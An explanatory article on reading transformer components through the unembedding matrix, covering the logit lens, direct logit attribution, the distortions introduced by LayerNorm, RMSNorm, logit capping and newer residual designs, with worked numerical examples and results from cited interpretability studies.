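# Reading Transformer Components in Vocabulary Space: What It Explains and What It Assumes

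## What does it mean to read a component in vocabulary space?

Vocabulary projection is a technique for interpreting transformer language models, the neural networks behind GPT-2 and most later chatbots. A transformer computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret just by looking at them. In its last step, the model multiplies a vector by a matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. In vocabulary projection, a researcher multiplies a vector from earlier in the model by the same matrix and looks at which words score highest. If the vector came from one identifiable part of the model, and the top words are "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", the researcher might conclude that this part promotes words for drinks.

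The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the technique needs no labelled data and no extra training. It is less clear whether the resulting word list explains anything, and the answer depends on how a transformer builds its output.

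### One token's path through the model

Given the prompt "The capital city of France is", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has a row in an embedding matrix, and that row becomes the starting vector at the token's position. The row is 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the position, whereas most current models supply positions inside the attention calculation.

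From then on, the vector at each position changes only by addition. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers influence one another only through what they add to it and later read from it. Here, a component is anything that adds a vector to the stream: an attention head, an MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer) or a single neuron inside an MLP layer.

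Attention heads move information between positions. At the word "is", a head compares a query vector, computed from the current position, with a key vector from every position so far. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the residual vector at each of those positions, multiplies it by a matrix of its own and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. Its output at position i is

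Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W

where xⱼ is the residual vector at position j (after a normalisation step at the start of the layer), aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and W is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The weights settle where information comes from, and W settles what the head takes from there and in what form it arrives. A head that attends from "is" to "France" can bring something about France to the position where the model has to predict the next word. Textbook descriptions usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running the heads separately and adding their outputs. Treating each head as its own component is therefore only a change of bookkeeping.

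MLP layers process each position separately. In the smallest GPT-2, each layer has 3,072 neurons, and neuron i has two learned vectors, a key kᵢ and a write vector vᵢ. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the residual vector x. The neuron's activation is mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ), where f is a simple nonlinear function, and the neuron adds mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum of these terms. In models that use biases, the output also includes a constant vector that doesn't belong to any neuron. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this form.

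So a neuron always writes along the same line, and only the amount varies with the text. When the amount is negative, the neuron suppresses the words at the top of its list. This is not rare in newer models, whose MLP layers multiply two signals together in each neuron (a "gated" design). *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction in these models had negative activations.

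The model normalises the vector that leaves the last layer. In GPT-2, this step subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, rescales each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias; many newer models skip the subtraction. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U, which has one column uₜ for every token t. The dot product of the normalised vector and uₜ is the logit of token t, and a softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a logit has no absolute scale, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often study a logit difference, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

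### Two claims that come apart

The final residual vector is the starting embedding plus everything the components added. Multiplication by U distributes over a sum. If one sets the final normalisation aside for the moment, the logit of token t is therefore

logit(t) = e·uₜ + Σ c·uₜ

where e is the embedding and c runs over the vectors that the components wrote at the last position. This is the additivity claim: the model's output is the sum of its components' contributions. Computing the separate terms is direct logit attribution. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Paris" and 0.5 to that of "Rome", it contributes 1.5 to the difference between them. The bookkeeping can go finer still. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each head's term by the position that the head drew on, then totals the pieces over stretches of the prompt to compare the contributions of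 two sources of input. Even the embedding has a term of its own. Since it carries no information from other positions, Elhage and colleagues observe, it can only encode which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

Each term measures a component's direct effect, which is what it adds to the output along the residual path when the outputs of all later components are held fixed. The total effect also includes the changes this causes in later components, and it can be quite different.

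The readout claim is that we can understand what a component writes through the tokens it scores highest. We can't show this with algebra alone, because any vector of the right length produces a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and people will find patterns in some rankings whatever their origin. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested how often people find such patterns in random vectors. They had graduate students in language processing look for concepts among the 30 top tokens of each vector, and mixed in random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The students matched 16% of the random vectors' top tokens to some concept for GPT-2, and 22.7% for a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text.

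In the same experiment, the outputs of whole MLP layers were hard to read, even though each is one term in an exact sum. The students could match only 11.8% of these outputs' top tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 19.7% in the Wikipedia model, slightly less than for random vectors. (These figures exclude concepts that consisted of punctuation and very common words; including them raises the figures to 46% and 39.4%.) With the same exclusion, the figures for the write vectors of single neurons were 36.7% and 55.1%. A layer's output is just a weighted sum of those write vectors, so adding them together must lose what made them readable. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) had already reported that in at least 68% of examples, a layer's top token differed from the top token of every single neuron in it.

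Components can also be readable without adding up exactly to the model's output. The standard example is the sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rebuild the first model's internal vectors from a small number of active directions at a time. Researchers train such models because many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, while the learned directions, or features, often correspond to one recognisable topic. Their top tokens can be very clear. But the features add up to only an approximation of the original vector, and the remainder isn't explained by any readable feature. Ferrando and colleagues report work that put this error at 1–15% of the variance, and other work in which the errors shifted the model's predictions far more than random noise did.

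### What people project, and what they learn from it

"Looking at the top tokens" covers several practices, which differ in which vector is multiplied. They appeared over a few years, roughly in order from the largest object to the smallest.

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a post, *interpreting GPT*. The lens takes the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, applies the final normalisation and multiplies by U. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers. Repeating this at each layer shows how the prediction changes. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the earliest readings were often nonsense or shallow guesses with the right part of speech. Plausible candidates appeared around the middle, and the later layers mostly refined them. After the words "model with 175", for example, the prediction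 at an intermediate layer was "million", but the final prediction was a comma. In another test the prompt repeated a sentence opening about the word "plasma". The correct continuation appeared only in the very last layers, although the repetition was plain in the text, so the information must have been somewhere in the model before then. Nostalgebraist warned in the post that the lens reveals "some of what is going on, not all of it".

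The logit lens doesn't show which component changed the model's guess. A year later, Elhage and colleagues studied this question in attention-only transformers with at most two layers. Comparing their approach with the logit lens, they argued that because the residual stream is a sum of many components' outputs, it is more natural to connect each output to the logits than to treat the stream as the fundamental object of study. Projecting a component's output into vocabulary space for a given input shows which tokens' logits the component raises or lowers. Direct logit attribution gives the same information for one chosen token. These results hold only for that input, because a head that carries "France" forward in one prompt will write something else in the next.

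A third option is to project fixed weights, which requires no input text. Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an MLP layer acts as a memory, in which a neuron's key detects a pattern in the text and its write vector stores a distribution over likely next tokens. To test the claim about write vectors, they projected those of the Wikipedia model and compared each one's top token with the word that followed the text on which the neuron was most active. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, agreement rose to as much as 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. They noted that the projection "assumes (naïvely)" that all layers share a single embedding space, and suggested that the lower layers might not.

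In 2022 Geva and colleagues separated what the weights determine from what the input determines. A neuron's contribution to the logit of token t is mᵢ(vᵢ·uₜ). The product vᵢ·uₜ is a static score, the same for every text, that ranks the tokens. The activation mᵢ is a dynamic coefficient that scales all the scores, and a negative activation reverses the ranking. In the paper's GPT-2 examples, one write vector has the top tokens "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", and another has "which", "whose", "whom", "where" and "who". A researcher can learn from such a list what the neuron would promote when active, but not when it is active. In Oskin's measurements, a component's contribution depends about equally on its weights and on when it fires, and the write vector alone narrows that contribution to about a seventh of the vocabulary. Attention heads also have fixed weights.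 Multiplying the embedding matrix, a head's W and U gives a table with a row and a column for every token, which lists how attending to one token would change the logit of each other token.

For a sparse autoencoder feature, the projected vector is the direction that the autoencoder adds when the feature is active. Zhang and colleagues describe a feature that researchers label a food feature because its highest-scoring tokens include "Food" and "food". The reading works the same way as for a write vector, but it describes a direction that the autoencoder learned for rebuilding activations, and the transformer has no separate part that corresponds to it.

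### What a reading takes for granted

All these projections are calculations on a vector, and none of them intervenes in the model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes the explanations they yield as correlational. The list "drinks, coffee, tea" explains what a neuron does to a prediction only if several other things are also true.

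- The sum has to be exact. The final normalisation divides by a number that depends on all the components together, so each component has a definite share only once that number is held fixed.
- The vector has to survive until the output. What a component writes stays in the stream unless a later one removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that do remove things. In a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, Oskin found that a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, against up to eight tenths for one written in the last third of the model.
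- The vector has to be in the output's coordinates. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and yield only gibberish under the logit lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) names shared coordinates as the assumption behind the logit lens, and the fitted lenses that researchers have since developed try to do without it by transforming the vector first.
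- The meaning has to fit single tokens. Many concepts take several tokens to write, and plenty of tokens are fragments of words or have more than one sense. A component could write something quite definite for which the vocabulary has no entry.
- The component has to act on the output, rather than on other components. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that records at each position which token came just before. A later head uses this record to find where the current token occurred earlier in the text, and copies whatever followed it there. The first head is indispensable to the prediction, yet its own direct push on the logits need not favour the right word. How common such indirect work is in full-sized models is an empirical matter, and one recent measurement is discouraging: in *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026), direct logit attributions for layers and their sublayers correlated at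 only 0.04 to 0.18 with the effect of actually removing what they wrote.

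## Is the model's output a sum of what its components write?

In a standard transformer, the additivity claim holds exactly up to the final normalisation. At the last position, the residual vector that leaves the last layer is

x = e + Σ aᵢ + Σ mₗ

where e is the embedding, the aᵢ are the outputs of the attention heads and the mₗ those of the MLP layers. Whether the output is still a sum depends on how one treats the division in the normalisation step.

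### The identity

Most current models use a normalisation called RMSNorm. It divides x by its root mean square,

ρ(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g. (Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) The gain can move to the other side of the dot product, where it rescales the unembedding vectors instead of x. The logit difference between two tokens A and B is then

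logit(A) − logit(B) = (w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ(x), with w = g ⊙ (u_A − u_B)

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, state the identity in this form, and in their models the computed terms matched the actual margin to within 0.05 on average.

GPT-2's normalisation, LayerNorm, also subtracts a mean and adds a bias, but the margin is still a sum. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so subtracting each component's own mean from it gives the same total. ρ then becomes the standard deviation of x. The bias b adds b·(u_A − u_B) to the margin, which is the same for every text and belongs to no component. Biases inside the attention and MLP layers are also constant vectors, and they need their own terms if one splits a layer into heads or neurons. GPT-2's embedding contributes two terms, one for the token and one for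 its position. If any of these terms is missing, the parts don't add up to the model's margin.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that neighbouring layers can absorb LayerNorm's mean subtraction, gain and bias. The division has to stay because the divisor changes with every input.

### A worked example

Take a model with four-dimensional vectors, one head, one MLP layer and a gain of 1 everywhere. At the last position, the components have written

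- embedding: (1, 0, 0, 1)
- head: (0, 1, 3, −1)
- MLP: (0, 0, 2, 3)

The sum is x = (1, 1, 5, 3). Its squared coordinates sum to 36, so their mean is 9 and ρ = 3. Let the unembedding vectors be (0, 0, 3, 0) for token A and (0, 0, 0, 3) for token B. The logits are then 15/3 = 5 and 9/3 = 3, a margin of 2 in favour of A.

We can split this margin using w = (0, 0, 3, −3). Its dot products with the three parts are −3, 12 and −3, and dividing by 3 gives −1 for the embedding, +4 for the head and −1 for the MLP. These add up to the full margin of 2. The head's contribution is twice the margin, which is normal when other contributions have the opposite sign, but it makes percentages of the total hard to interpret.

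### Why researchers split logit differences

The same calculation works for a single logit, but the result is harder to interpret because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component that adds 5 to every logit may contribute more to the correct answer's logit than any other component, yet it has no effect on the prediction and contributes zero to any logit difference.

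Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, use a single token and subtract the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary from that token's own. This also removes any shift shared by all logits. They describe the result as how much a component raises the token's probability, which is only roughly right. A small contribution changes a token's log-probability by its effect on that token's logit, minus its average effect on all logits weighted by their tokens' current probabilities. The plain average instead gives a rare word fragment the same weight as the second most likely token. A logit difference has the opposite weakness because it depends on which one token is chosen for comparison. A head that separates "Paris" from "Rome" may do nothing to separate "Paris" from "the".

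Probabilities don't split into a sum. If A and B were the only two tokens, the margin of 2 would give A a probability of 0.88. Starting from even odds and adding the shares in the model's order, the embedding lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.27, the head raises it to 0.95 and the MLP lowers it to 0.88. The head's effect depends on this order. It raises the probability by 0.68 here, but would raise it by 0.76 if its share were added last and by 0.48 if it were added first. The shares do add up in the log odds, so each component multiplies the odds by a fixed factor (e⁴, or about 55, for the head), but the resulting change in probability depends on what the probability was before.

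### Freezing the scale

The split treats ρ as a fixed number, 3 in the example, which researchers call freezing the normalisation. This is exact for describing a single run, since ρ was 3 in that run. But a component's share does not reliably predict what would happen without that component.

If the head contributes +4 to a margin of 2, deleting it should leave −2. The remaining vector is (1, 0, 2, 4), and its dot product with w is −6. With the frozen scale, the margin is −6/3 = −2, as predicted. But the model would recompute the scale. The root mean square of the shorter vector is about 2.29, so the actual margin is −2.62, and the head's direct effect is 4.62 rather than 4. (The MLP's output stays fixed here, as it must for a direct effect.)

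The size of the discrepancy follows from the algebra. Let M be the margin (without any constant bias term), s the component's share, and ρ′ the scale after deletion. The rest of the margin, M − s, gets multiplied by ρ/ρ′, so

direct effect − share = (1 − ρ/ρ′)(M − s)

A component that is small compared with x hardly changes the scale, so the first factor is close to zero. The error can still be large relative to the component's share, because the second factor is everything that the other components contribute. If the other components contribute 20 and deleting a head raises that by 1%, the error is 0.2, which may well be more than the head's whole share.

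The next table shows this for all three parts of the example. Its last column gives a third way of assigning credit, which is to add the parts in the model's order, normalise after each step and record how the margin changes.

| Part | Share with frozen scale | Effect of having the part, by deletion | Change when added in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −1 | −1.29 | −4.24 |
| Head | +4 | +4.62 | +9.67 |
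| MLP | −1 | −3.43 | −3.43 |
| Total | 2 | −0.09 | 2 |

The deletion effects don't add up to the margin. The MLP has the largest gap between its share (−1) and its deletion effect (−3.43). Much of what it writes lengthens x, which shrinks the logits of both tokens, and freezing the scale leaves out this effect.

The numbers in the last column are the changes that a logit lens would show from one step to the next. Like the frozen shares, they add up to 2, but the individual values are very different. So there is more than one exact way to write the output as a sum over components, and exactness alone is no reason to prefer −1, +4 and −1. The argument for the frozen scale is that it applies the same linear function to every component, whatever their order.

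Gao and Gao therefore call their decomposition an accounting identity and do not treat it as a test of whether they have found the right mechanism. The decomposition would hold just as well in a model with random weights.

Some uses of the sum hardly depend on the scale. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* introduces the decomposition "ignoring layer normalization", which does little harm to its comparison of two parts of the prompt. Dividing both contributions by the same positive number can't change which is larger, provided the unembedding vectors already include the gain. Comparisons between prompts are less reliable. A head may write the same vector in two prompts and get a share of 4 in one and 2 in the other because the other components wrote twice as much in the second.

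### How far off the frozen scale is in real models

Baroni and colleagues measured the discrepancy in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They computed each attention head's contribution to the logit of the correct next token in two ways. First, they used direct logit attribution with the frozen scale. Second, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual vector, normalised again and recorded the actual change in the logit. The average gap between the two results was 49% of the average size of the actual change (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

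They then repeated the comparison on a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. This version divides by a constant, the average standard deviation at the moment of the switch, instead of each vector's own standard deviation. Replacing all the normalisation layers at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained for a few steps in between, with an extra penalty that kept the scale similar across positions. This took 300 training steps for the smallest GPT-2 and 800 for the largest. The gap in the resulting model was 0%, as expected, because the two calculations are the same formula once the divisor is constant. As a control, they fine-tuned a copy for equally long with LayerNorm in place. Its gap was 58%, so the fine-tuning itself did not eliminate the gap.

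The 49% is a reason for caution, but it may overstate the error for most researchers' use of the method. Baroni and colleagues scored single logits. By the formula above, the error grows with the size of the quantity being split, and a single logit includes any offset that all tokens share. Taking a logit difference cancels that offset and its part of the error. The 49% is also an average over all heads, most of which do little on a given text. Baroni and colleagues didn't report the gap for logit differences or for the few heads with the largest shares, which researchers usually go on to interpret.

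On held-out text of the kind used for fine-tuning, removing LayerNorm raised the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct token) only slightly. GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.080 without LayerNorm, against 3.013 for the copy that kept it. For the largest GPT-2, the losses were 2.505 and 2.480. More training didn't close the gap. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident, partly because certain neurons that work through the normalisation had lost their effect. The largest one did so badly on a handful of unusual sequences that its average loss on one dataset rose to 130. A researcher who wants an exact decomposition can therefore get one by studying a slightly different model.

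Removing LayerNorm does not make the rest of the network linear. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would show. The estimates were no better without LayerNorm, which many researchers had blamed for the method's errors.

### What a gradient leaves out

With the scale frozen, the direction in the residual stream that the output is sensitive to is w. Differentiating through the normalisation removes part of w. Suppose that in the worked example a further component wrote an exact copy of x. The vector and ρ would both double, so the margin would stay at 2, but with the scale frozen, the new component would get half the credit. In general, RMSNorm removes all information about the length of x, so the gradient has no part along x and equals the part of w at right angles to x, divided by ρ.

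*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this removes in video classifiers built on selective scan, a type of recurrent layer that replaces attention. These networks also have a residual stream and a normalisation before the final matrix, so the same algebra applies. Leaving out the constant bias, the removed part has length |logit|/√d, which was 32–44% of the length of the readout direction in these models. In the example, it is 2/√4 = 1, or 24% of the readout direction's length of 4.24.

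These percentages overstate how much of the direction's length is lost. Removing a part with 44% of the length leaves 90% of it, because the removed part is at right angles to the rest. But components can be affected more than the direction is, because they add up to x and many of them point partly along x. In the example, the gradient gives the embedding −1.22, the head +3.28 and the MLP −2.06. These add up to zero, as they must for any function whose output doesn't depend on the length of its input. A gradient therefore measures sensitivity to small changes and can't be used to divide the margin among the components.

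Components also make sizeable changes to the residual stream. In the video models, the median block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient along the path from the stream before a block to the stream after it, which gives exactly the change in the last column of the table. To test this, they removed and restored parts of the video in order of attributed importance and tracked the classifier's output. Accounting for the normalisation in this way made a measurable but modest difference to the explanations. On Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of human actions, the score for ranking regions within frames rose from 0.396 with the plain readout direction to 0.433 with the averaged one. On a second dataset it rose from 0.348 to 0.364, while the score for ranking whole frames stayed about the same.

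In language models, results for logit differences are more reassuring. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) took pairs of prompts with two possible answers and computed the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the final residual vector. If the normalisation tilted this gradient differently for every prompt, the gradients would partly cancel when averaged. In 13 models, the average gradient was at least 99.96% as long as it would have been if all the gradients had pointed the same way. The two findings are compatible because the part that drops out is proportional to the logit or margin and shrinks as the vectors get longer. Tanyel and Ayvaz took their gradients halfway between the states of two prompts with opposite answers, where the margin is likely to be small.

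### Where the layers normalise

All of this assumes a pre-norm transformer, in which components write to a stream that the model normalises only at the end. Each layer also normalises its own input, but it does so on a copy. The output is still a sum under some common variations of this design. For instance, some transformers run the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel on the same input, instead of running the MLP after the attention. Both outputs are still added to the stream. The only difference is that the MLP's input doesn't include what the attention heads in the same layer have just written.

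Normalising after a layer is more complicated, because "post-norm" refers to two different designs. In one, the layer's output is normalised before it joins the stream:

x ← x + Norm(f(x))

*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, describes normalising both the input and the output of every attention and MLP layer. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises only the output, as *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) notes. The final vector is still an exact sum of what the layers add. But dividing a layer's output among its heads or neurons now requires freezing a second scale, which depends on all the heads or neurons in that layer. The output normalisation also has its own gain, and anyone projecting a neuron's write vector has to apply that gain first.

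In the other design, the model normalises the stream itself after each addition:

x ← Norm(x + f(x))

*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a residual connection as a pair of weights, one on the old stream and one on the new output. In pre-norm both weights are 1. In post-norm both are 1 divided by the standard deviation of the sum, so they vary with the input. Every later layer therefore rescales what an early component wrote, and each layer's gain also changes its direction. The final vector can still be written as a sum, but only if one scale per layer is frozen, and the term for an early component is no longer the vector it wrote. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested a hybrid that uses post-norm only for its MLP layers. The hybrid improved results significantly at 1.2 billion parameters, but training diverged at 3 billion.

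### A cap on the logits

Gemma 2 applies another nonlinearity after the unembedding. It replaces each logit z with 30·tanh(z/30), which keeps all logits between −30 and 30. Raw logits of 10 and 0 become 9.6 and 0, so their difference barely changes. Raw logits of 40 and 30 also differ by 10, but they become 26.1 and 22.8, which differ by only 3.3.

This undermines one reason for working with logit differences. A component that raises all raw logits by the same amount now changes the prediction, because it moves them to a flatter part of the curve. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes that in training, too, a shift shared by all logits is no longer an exact symmetry under the cap.

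Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much the cap matters. On their tasks, the raw logits of Gemma 2's candidate answers typically had a magnitude of about 42, where the slope of the cap's curve is roughly a fifth. They ran the same weights on the same prompts with and without the cap. A linear approximation missed the effect of exchanging the final residual vector by a median of 6.1% with the cap and 3.3% without it. The lower figure is within the range of other model families. Most of the added error came from the cap and the final normalisation acting together, because the normalisation bends the path between two states outward, to where the cap's curve is flatter. If the path had been straight, the cap's part of the error would have been less than a quarter as large.

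A simple remedy is to split the raw logits and apply the cap afterwards. The identity then holds as before, but a contribution of 4 to the raw margin may amount to less than 1 in the margin that the softmax receives.

### Replacements for the residual sum

Several large models released in 2026 no longer have a single stream to which every component adds with equal weight. Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance proposed the first of the two designs now in use, hyper-connections. The model keeps n copies of the residual stream, which start out identical and then diverge. If X is the matrix whose rows are the n streams, a layer f updates it by

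X ← BX + C f(AX)

Here A holds n weights for combining the streams into one input, C holds n weights for distributing the output over the streams, and B is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams. The weights can depend on the input. After the last layer, the model adds the streams, normalises the total and multiplies by the unembedding matrix as usual.

This looks like the end of the additivity claim, but multiplying out the updates shows that most of it survives. A layer writes multiples of one and the same vector to all the streams (*Depth Memory* (2026) describes this as a rank-one update), and the later mixing only recombines those multiples. In the final total, the layer's output appears once, multiplied by a single number:

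s = (1, …, 1) · B_last ⋯ B_next · C

where the matrices B belong to the layers that come after it. So the final vector is a weighted sum. The direction of each component's output is unchanged, and its top tokens are the same as before. To get its share of the margin, one has to know s, and in the original design s can be negative, in which case the component suppresses the tokens that its output seems to promote.

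The AI company DeepSeek found that unconstrained mixing made training large models unstable. *mHC* (2025) attributes this to the loss of the identity path, which carries a vector forward unchanged in an ordinary residual stream. Its fix, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using this method in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. In that model, 20 rounds of rescaling approximately enforce the constraint on B, and the entries of C lie between 0 and 2.

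The constraint also helps interpretation. If every column of B sums to 1, mixing moves material between streams without changing their total. In a model that adds up its streams at the end, the mixing matrices then drop out of the formula, and s is the sum of the entries of C. With four streams, s lies between 0 and 8. If a model combined its final streams with learned weights, the matrices would stay in the formula, though the mixing might still not matter much. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that trained models barely mix their streams and rely on selective reading and writing, and *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that removing the mixing causes little loss of quality.

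The other design, attention residuals, departs further from a sum. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses it, according to Kimi (2026). Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the extra cost at about 4% in training and 2% in use, for a small but consistent improvement. The motivation is that in an ordinary stream each new output joins a growing total, so late layers have less and less influence on it. With attention residuals, a layer receives a weighted average of earlier outputs instead of their sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the weight of output oᵢ at a given layer as

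αᵢ = softmax over i of (q · RMSNorm(oᵢ))

where q is a query vector for that layer. Kimi K3 also has a learned query for the final output, so the vector that reaches the unembedding matrix is itself such an average, Σ αᵢoᵢ.

A researcher can still divide the margin of one run into terms, αᵢ(w·oᵢ)/ρ, but must now freeze the weights αᵢ as well as ρ. Because a softmax makes the weights sum to 1, changing one output changes the weights of all the others. If the three vectors in the worked example had weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the margin would be 4.0 instead of 2, even though the components wrote the same vectors. To save memory, models can group consecutive layers into blocks and give each finished block a single weight, which all the components in it share. Every layer has its own average, so there is no single running vector to apply a logit lens to.

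The weights do not always make a model easier to interpret, because they may not show which layers it relies on. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tested this by masking groups of sources and rescaling the remaining weights. In a model trained with attention residuals from the start, the masking revealed three localised patterns of dependence. The comparison was an ordinary model to which the experimenters had attached routing weights that favoured recent layers. Its weights only reproduced that built-in schedule.

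## Why would the output matrix make sense of a vector written earlier?

If the scale is frozen, projecting what a component writes through the unembedding matrix U gives exactly what it adds to each logit, whichever layer it is in. But the resulting word list may not describe what the component does in the model, because training only requires the vector leaving the last layer to fit U.

U also gives a list of top tokens for a head that writes a signal for a later layer, but that list describes a side effect of the signal. The readout claim therefore depends on components writing mostly in the output's coordinates, so that a direction means the same thing where a component writes it as where U reads it.

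### Reasons to expect shared coordinates

The logit lens post, *interpreting GPT*, gives two reasons. First, a layer computes x + f(x), so anything already in the stream keeps its direction by default. To rotate the whole stream by 90 degrees, a layer would have to write a vector 1.4 times as long as the stream itself. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours many small changes over one large change. A change of size 1 in one layer incurs a penalty of 1, while changes of size 0.1 in each of ten layers incur a total penalty of 0.1.

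The training objective gives a third reason. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, expanded the loss of a residual network as

L(h_end) ≈ L(hᵢ) + Σⱼ Fⱼ(hⱼ)·∂L/∂hⱼ

where hⱼ is the vector entering layer j, Fⱼ is what the layer adds, and the sum runs over layer i and all later layers. The approximation is good if each layer's output is small. Training lowers the left side, so it favours layers whose outputs point down the gradient of the loss. Each layer then improves the final prediction a little.

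For a language model, one can work out which way is down. Leaving out the final normalisation, the downhill direction after the last layer is

u_y − Σₜ pₜuₜ

where y is the correct next token and pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t. This is the correct token's unembedding vector minus the average of what the model currently expects, so a component that writes it is writing in output coordinates. At earlier layers, the gradient passes back through every later layer, and each one multiplies it by (I + J)ᵀ, where J describes how that layer's output responds to its input. The identity matrix I carries the output's coordinates back unchanged. The J terms add any other direction that later layers can turn into a better prediction. The argument is therefore strong for the last layers and weaker the further back one goes.

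Jastrzębski and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers fit this pattern. In four networks, the layers' outputs pointed down the gradient on average, most clearly in the later layers. When the final classifier was attached after each layer of the last stage, its accuracy rose gradually. But in two of the networks, the first few layers changed the vector by up to twice its length. Removing those layers ruined the predictions, while removing most later layers had little effect. The researchers concluded that early layers build new representations and later layers refine them.

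In GPT-2, nostalgebraist also found an abrupt change at the start. After a single layer, the stream already looked more like the final prediction than like the input token, whereas gradual change would have left the early layers resembling the input. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, so it had not vanished completely, and the rare word "plasma" remained strikingly well preserved.

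### Private directions

By contrast, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) argues in general terms that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and that only the last layers have to align with U.

This problem arises when some layers use directions that have a different meaning at the output. In the four-dimensional example from the previous section, the head also wrote a 1 in the second coordinate. This affects neither token's logit, but a later neuron with the key (0, 1, 0, 0) would respond to it. The problem is different from the arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating every vector that the model writes and every vector that reads from the stream, including the columns of U, leaves all dot products unchanged, and therefore all word lists too.

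In a real vocabulary, such a signal would show up in the word list, because with tens of thousands of unembedding vectors in 768 dimensions, every direction normally affects at least one token.

Several results suggest that models keep information in directions that U reads poorly. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) studied language models that fail at counting. A probe, a simple linear model fitted to read a quantity from a vector, recovered the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.997) from the average of the vectors at the positions of the items to be counted. The logit lens gave the right number from the same averaged vectors at most 23.4% of the time. The probe's direction had an average cosine of 0.035 with the output directions, compared with 0.115 for a probe of the token the model was about to produce and about 0.012 for random directions. No single position in the model holds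 the averaged vector, but even at the position where the model had to answer, the lens was right at most 41.6% of the time. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and the models' poor counting suggests that they mostly failed to use it here.

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a transformer that classifies sprays of particles in physics experiments, a later layer seems to translate the information for the output classifier. At one layer, the classifier scored 0.111 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so its reading was mostly backwards. A probe fitted to the same layer scored 0.977, almost as high as the full model's 0.979. The next attention block raised the classifier's score by 0.862, apparently by turning the signal into the coordinates that the classifier uses. This is weaker evidence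 about language models, because that block gathers the particles into a separate summary vector, and the particles' own vectors have no identity path to the output.

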